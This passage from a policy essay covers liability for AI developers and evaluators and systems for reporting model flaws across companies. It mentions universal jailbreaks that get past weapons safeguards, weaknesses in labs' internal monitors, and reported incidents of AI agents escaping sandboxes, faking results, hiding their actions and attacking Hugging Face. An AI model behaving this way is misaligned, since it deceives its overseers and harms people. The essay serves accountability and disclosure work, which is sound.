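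Suppose Heron's model issues a command to delete a family's photographs, and another company's software, built into the product, carries it out without asking. If both the model and the software are defective, the family can recover full compensation from either company. Heron's business customers could not claim under the directive for their lost records, because it covers people, not firms, and excludes data used for professional purposes. They would have to rely on their contracts or on ordinary negligence law.

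The directive lists the parties who can be liable, such as manufacturers, makers of components, importers and, in some cases, distributors and online platforms. It doesn't list certifiers, evaluators or red teams, but a reviewer could still become liable by supplying part of the product. If a firm that tests Heron also sells the monitor that runs inside it, the firm may count as the maker of a component and be liable if that monitor is defective.

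Two other rules prevent a developer from avoiding liability by relying on its reviewers' failure. First, its liability to the injured person is not reduced because someone else's omission contributed to the harm. This holds even if five evaluators were careless, although national law may let the developer recover some of the money from them afterwards. Second, in countries that keep the defence, the developer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given scientific and technical knowledge at the time. But the standard is the most advanced knowledge available, and five reviewers who share a blind spot may all fall well short of that.

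### California, New York and Congress

American law also concentrates on developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents. They must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but they do not have to hire any. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a yearly independent audit, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, puts similar duties on large developers.

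In both states the attorney general can seek penalties from a developer, up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeated violations in New York. Neither law requires an evaluator to hold a licence or creates a claim against an evaluator that misses something.

Two bills introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 would likewise create no new liability for outside evaluators. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make developers submit their most advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers, and in some cases the companies that deploy AI, over defective systems.

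An early version of another California bill, SB 813, took a different approach. The state would have approved private bodies to certify AI systems, much as it grants licences. Certified developers would have had a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage, which would have given developers a strong reason to hire a reviewer. But if the certifier missed a fault and owed nothing to the public, the victim might have had nobody to sue. A legislature that lets a certificate protect the developer should make the certifier liable for issuing it carelessly.

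Evaluators in the United States can be sued under older negligence law. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corp.* (1967), a federal court allowed a claim that Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing body, had carelessly approved a fire extinguisher that exploded and hurt someone. Under a widely used rule, a person who carelessly performs safety work for someone else may have to pay for physical harm to third parties who relied on the work or whose risk it increased. Courts are much more reluctant to impose liability when the loss is only financial. In *Ultramares v. Touche*, a 1931 case about auditors, New York's highest court warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Defendants would probably cite that warning against Heron's customers.

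### Should reviewers pay for what they miss?

The main argument for making reviewers liable is that liability gives them a reason to take care. Suppose an extra test costs an evaluator €50,000 and would reduce the chance of a €10 million loss by one percentage point. The test would prevent €100,000 in losses on average, so it is worth running. An evaluator that never pays for a miss saves €50,000 by skipping the test. If it had to pay the full loss whenever the skipped test would have caught the fault, skipping would cost it €100,000 on average, so it would run the test.

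That incentive weakens when several reviewers share a failure. If three evaluators skip the test and a court divides the loss equally among them, each expects to pay about €33,000, which is less than the test costs. They may all skip it, just as bystanders may each leave it to someone else to call for help. Giving the duty to one named reviewer avoids this, and so does a professional penalty that doesn't shrink when others are also at fault.

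The other argument is about compensation, and PIP's bankruptcy illustrates it well. A leading AI developer could usually compensate victims by itself, but high-risk systems will also come from small companies that could go out of business after one serious failure.

However, liability could leave fewer reviewers. If all of PIP's estimated 400,000 victims had received the average award of €16,555, the total would have been about €6.6 billion. No nonprofit evaluator could insure against a loss of that size, and one that tried might have to spend more on premiums than on testing. Careful evaluators might well leave first, since they have the most to lose from a single miss.

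The evaluators that remained might write less useful reports. An evaluator that fears a lawsuit has reason to narrow its scope, surround each finding with disclaimers and leave out suspicions it can't prove. Before OpenAI released its flattering model in April 2025, its experts' most useful warning was that the model felt slightly off, and a lawyer would have been unlikely to encourage an outside firm to put that in writing. The French rulings could even lead reviewers to check less, because the courts found TÜV Rheinland at fault for what its auditors missed in the things they did check.

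We can't tell from the PIP case how strong these effects are. The courts ruled years after the audits, so the threat of paying could hardly have influenced the audits, and nobody has measured whether French certifiers have since become more careful or German ones less careful.

Requiring every certifier to examine a short list of records would be a fairly simple remedy for the temptation to look away. Failing to examine them would then be a breach as well, and a certifier that had examined everything on the list and acted on what it found would have a good defence. The list for implants would have included purchases of gel, and the list for an AI system could include the number of screened and unscreened requests.

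The case for liability also differs between reviewers. It is reasonable to hold a notified body liable for carelessness, because it takes a fee, works to a legal standard, can keep a product off the market and issues a certificate that strangers rely on. An evaluator that only advises a developer has less power and often no agreed standard, so it should be liable only for the tests it said it had done. A volunteer red teamer who misses a fault has promised nothing to anyone, and the threat of a lawsuit would mostly deter volunteers from looking for faults.

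## One flaw in many models: how red teams' findings reach everyone who needs them

A volunteer red teamer discovers that messages written in a certain style make Heron ignore its safeguards. Heron's developer hears about the flaw and fixes it within a week. The same messages may work on models from four other companies. If nobody tells those companies, their customers are no safer than before.

In late 2023, outside researchers found that a repetitive request could make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 give out fragments of personal information from its training data. They worked with OpenAI to fix the flaw before publishing it, according to OAIMA's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* (2025). Reporting should work this way when a flaw involves one company. In March 2025, more than 30 researchers, including some who had found the GPT-3.5 flaw, proposed a system for the harder cases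 that involve several companies in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Ruth Appel, one of its lead authors, says in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) that AI flaws are often "transferable", meaning that a flaw in one system can also exist in others with similar training data or design.

### Telling a dozen companies

The volunteer first has to work out which other models have the flaw. The obvious way is to try the messages on them, but deliberately seeking harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and a company might close the volunteer's account or even sue. The volunteer may also need to tell people besides the developers. At a 2024 workshop, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said it was unclear whom to tell about a flaw in a model that other companies had built into their own products, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through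 Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. One form had 7 fields and another had 53, and only three systems let the finder stay anonymous. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) says that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Many finders will therefore tell only one company, and *FLARE-AI* found little evidence that developers pass such reports on to competitors.

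Some companies hardly respond. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), Rich Barton-Cooper describes emailing SpaceXAI (then called xAI) about a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on many kinds of harmful request. The email included redacted evidence that the model would explain how to build a chemical weapon, but he received only an automated reply.

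OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks that could help someone make such weapons, but only from researchers they accept who sign a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether these agreements allow a researcher to warn a second company about the same jailbreak. A researcher who used the official channel may therefore be less free to warn Heron's competitors than one who did not.

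It would be harsh to blame the volunteer for stopping after one report. Heron's developer is easier to blame because it knows the flaw is real, can guess that similar models have it, and could warn its competitors in an afternoon. If it also forbade the volunteer to warn them, it is responsible for much of their ignorance.

### A standard report, legal protection and a centre

The first of the 2025 proposal's three parts is a standard report that gives developers what they need to reproduce a flaw and judge how urgent it is. A finder who uses it agrees to rules such as not harming users and protecting their privacy.

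FLARE-AI, a free tool released in July 2026, puts this into practice. It starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Merely possessing such material can be illegal, so the tool refers those cases to the authorities. Otherwise, the finder has to fill in only six fields but can add details such as the exact model version, which most existing forms have no separate field for. The finder then chooses who gets the report.

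Under the second part, companies would promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith. Legislation may also be needed. At the 2024 workshop, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said existing legal protections cover security testing, but the law also needs to cover tests for problems such as bias and harmful answers. A promise from one developer is also of limited use when a flaw affects five, because a volunteer who tries the messages on the other four models needs protection from all four companies.

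The most ambitious part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass reports to the affected developers and keep a public record of known flaws and how developers responded. Because it would receive reports from many finders, it could also compare their lists and estimate how many flaws they had all missed. At present, finders and developers each see only a few of the lists.

### Once the report has arrived

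Software security has had a centre like this since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. It takes reports of flaws, works with all the affected companies on fixes, and publishes a notice afterwards. Known flaws also get a shared identifier, called a CVE number, so two companies can tell whether they are discussing the same one. The finder traditionally keeps quiet for a few months while the companies work on a fix, and can then publish, so no company can suppress the finding for ever. Investigators can also establish afterwards who was told and when.

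Suppose an AI centre sends the volunteer's report to all five developers on 1 March and gives them three months to fix the flaw. Four fix it. The fifth never opens the report, and in July a criminal uses the flaw to get help from its model. In February the fifth developer could reasonably have said that it didn't know about the flaw, but by July that is no longer a reasonable excuse, because leaving a safety report unopened for four months is negligent. The volunteer and the other four developers did what they could.

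The bystander effect should be weaker here than among reviewers who share one system, because no developer can rely on a competitor to fix its model. The effect could return if the flaw were in software that all five developers use, since each could wait for another to fix it.

A developer may receive a report and still be unable to fix the flaw in time. Google has said that problems of this kind need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even a developer that has no fix can warn customers or switch off the affected feature, so it still bears some responsibility if it does nothing.

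A dated record would also remove developers' incentive to ignore findings. Legal scholars have warned that developers may avoid documenting their models' risks because the documents could later help prove negligence in court. Ignoring an email is safer for a developer if only the sender knows about it, but the developer gains nothing by staying silent if a centre has recorded the delivery.

However, a centre could itself cause a shared miss. If its staff wrongly decide that a flaw affects only Heron, that one mistake will leave the other four developers unaware of the flaw. Finders should therefore stay free to contact companies directly, as FLARE-AI allows.

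### Who hears about a flaw in 2026

No AI centre of this kind is fully working yet. The existing channels reach different people.

| Channel | Who can report | Who receives the report | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's reward programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks | Accepted researchers | The company that runs the programme | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic's programme for hacking-related jailbreaks | Anyone | Anthropic, and any other affected company the finder tells | Covers only Fable 5; unpaid |
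| Frontier Model Forum | Six large companies | The other members | Confidential |
| FLARE-AI | Anyone | A few organisations at launch | Still a demonstration |
| California's reporting portal | Developers and the public | The state | Legal duty covers only the gravest incidents |

Anthropic set up its hacking programme after the US government's action against Fable 5 in June. People who find flaws don't have to sign a non-disclosure agreement and may publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic still runs a closed programme for weapons-related jailbreaks. They suspect the difference between the two programmes is due more to outside pressure than to the severity of the risk.

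The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws, threats and dangerous abilities. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, they have since exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks and used them to make their models safer. This sharing probably does more than any other channel to get a known flaw fixed at several companies. But outsiders can't see which member heard about a flaw or when, so it is hard to hold a member to account for ignoring one. SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are not members, although the Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside it.

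### Attackers, noise and secrets

A collection of unfixed flaws would be very useful to a criminal, and even AI safety specialists can be targets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. FLARE-AI reduces this danger by not storing reports centrally, but it can't by itself provide the public record that a coordination centre would keep. A centre could publish who was told and when, and keep the technical details private or delete them.

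Deadlines are also riskier for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't repair the copies on other people's computers. Publishing the method after three months could leave those copies exposed for good, so it may be better to publish only that a flaw exists and how serious it is.

Easier reporting will bring more useless reports. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own body, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that loosely defined reporting systems produce noise that hides the serious cases. A developer that gets 10,000 reports a month has some excuse for missing one, but much less if the centre had already reproduced the flaw and marked it urgent.

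The Frontier Model Forum also says that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing an advantage over competitors. These fears matter more when findings come from evaluators who work inside companies than when they come from volunteers, who have seen only what any customer could see. METR staff have helped find weaknesses in the internal monitoring of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone who knows both systems can notice a weakness they share, but describing it to one company might reveal how the other's monitor works. Evaluators' contracts could allow them to pass on a general warning without naming its source.

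### Reports to the state

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers narrowed the definition so that some kinds of incident count only if they actually cause harm. If Heron deleted a thousand companies' backups and nobody was hurt, its developer would probably not have to report it.

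A state official told lawmakers on 10 August that the break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" either, according to Mission Local. Dangerous deception by a model can count as an incident, but not if it happens in an evaluation meant to bring it out. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that nobody in government can therefore tell how often models have escaped at companies that chose not to mention it.

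SB 53 has some requirements for models that only their developer uses. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, incident reports must state whether the incident involved internal use, and large developers must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use to the state, normally every three months. The summaries may help the state, but they are confidential, so they don't reach other developers whose models behave in the same way.

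OpenAI, which had opposed California's SB 53, asked the state in August to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. It wants developers to watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). That would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not cover the message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May or the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own software store. Those were the warnings that could have prevented the attack.

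The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies should report near misses through voluntary channels, because broad legal duties would discourage them from sharing early signs of trouble. That worry is reasonable, but a voluntary channel lets a company keep quiet about an embarrassing near miss. A compromise would be to require short, confidential reports of near misses and promise not to penalise a company for what it reports promptly.

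New York and Illinois have also passed laws that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems wouldn't apply to Heron, but the Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act mainly covers models on the EU market, so a research model that never leaves its developer may fall outside it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) concludes that California still has to make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents.

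### Why the same thing keeps happening

Other developers can learn from a flaw report what a model did, but they also need to know why, in case their own training will produce the same behaviour. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, METR set out how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. Its Frontier Risk Report in May had documented 44 cases in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents had escaped from test environments, and some had faked results or tried to hide what they had done.

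METR wants companies to log all such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it. The investigators would establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, and whether the agents deceived people or would have gone further. To find the cause, they would search the training data for earlier cases in which the model had done something similar, and check whether training had rewarded it. They might also retrain a model without part of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. They would then check whether the company's planned remedy deals with the cause.

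This requires permission to run the models, read complete records and interview staff. METR got only part of that access at OpenAI in August. It admits that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts sooner. A competitor that is training a similar model can't wait months, so the early facts should include anything that would help it look for the same behaviour.

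Experts disagree about how much these incidents have in common. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks that similar behaviour at several developers suggests a problem that is hard to fix and not specific to one company. Another expert in the article calls it misleading to say that the agents "went rogue", because people had built them to hack and put them in flawed or permissive environments. If Hobbhahn is right, other developers most need to know about the training, which is also what a company will least want to reveal. If the other expert is right, they mostly need a description of the test environment and its weaknesses, which OpenAI has already published in some detail.
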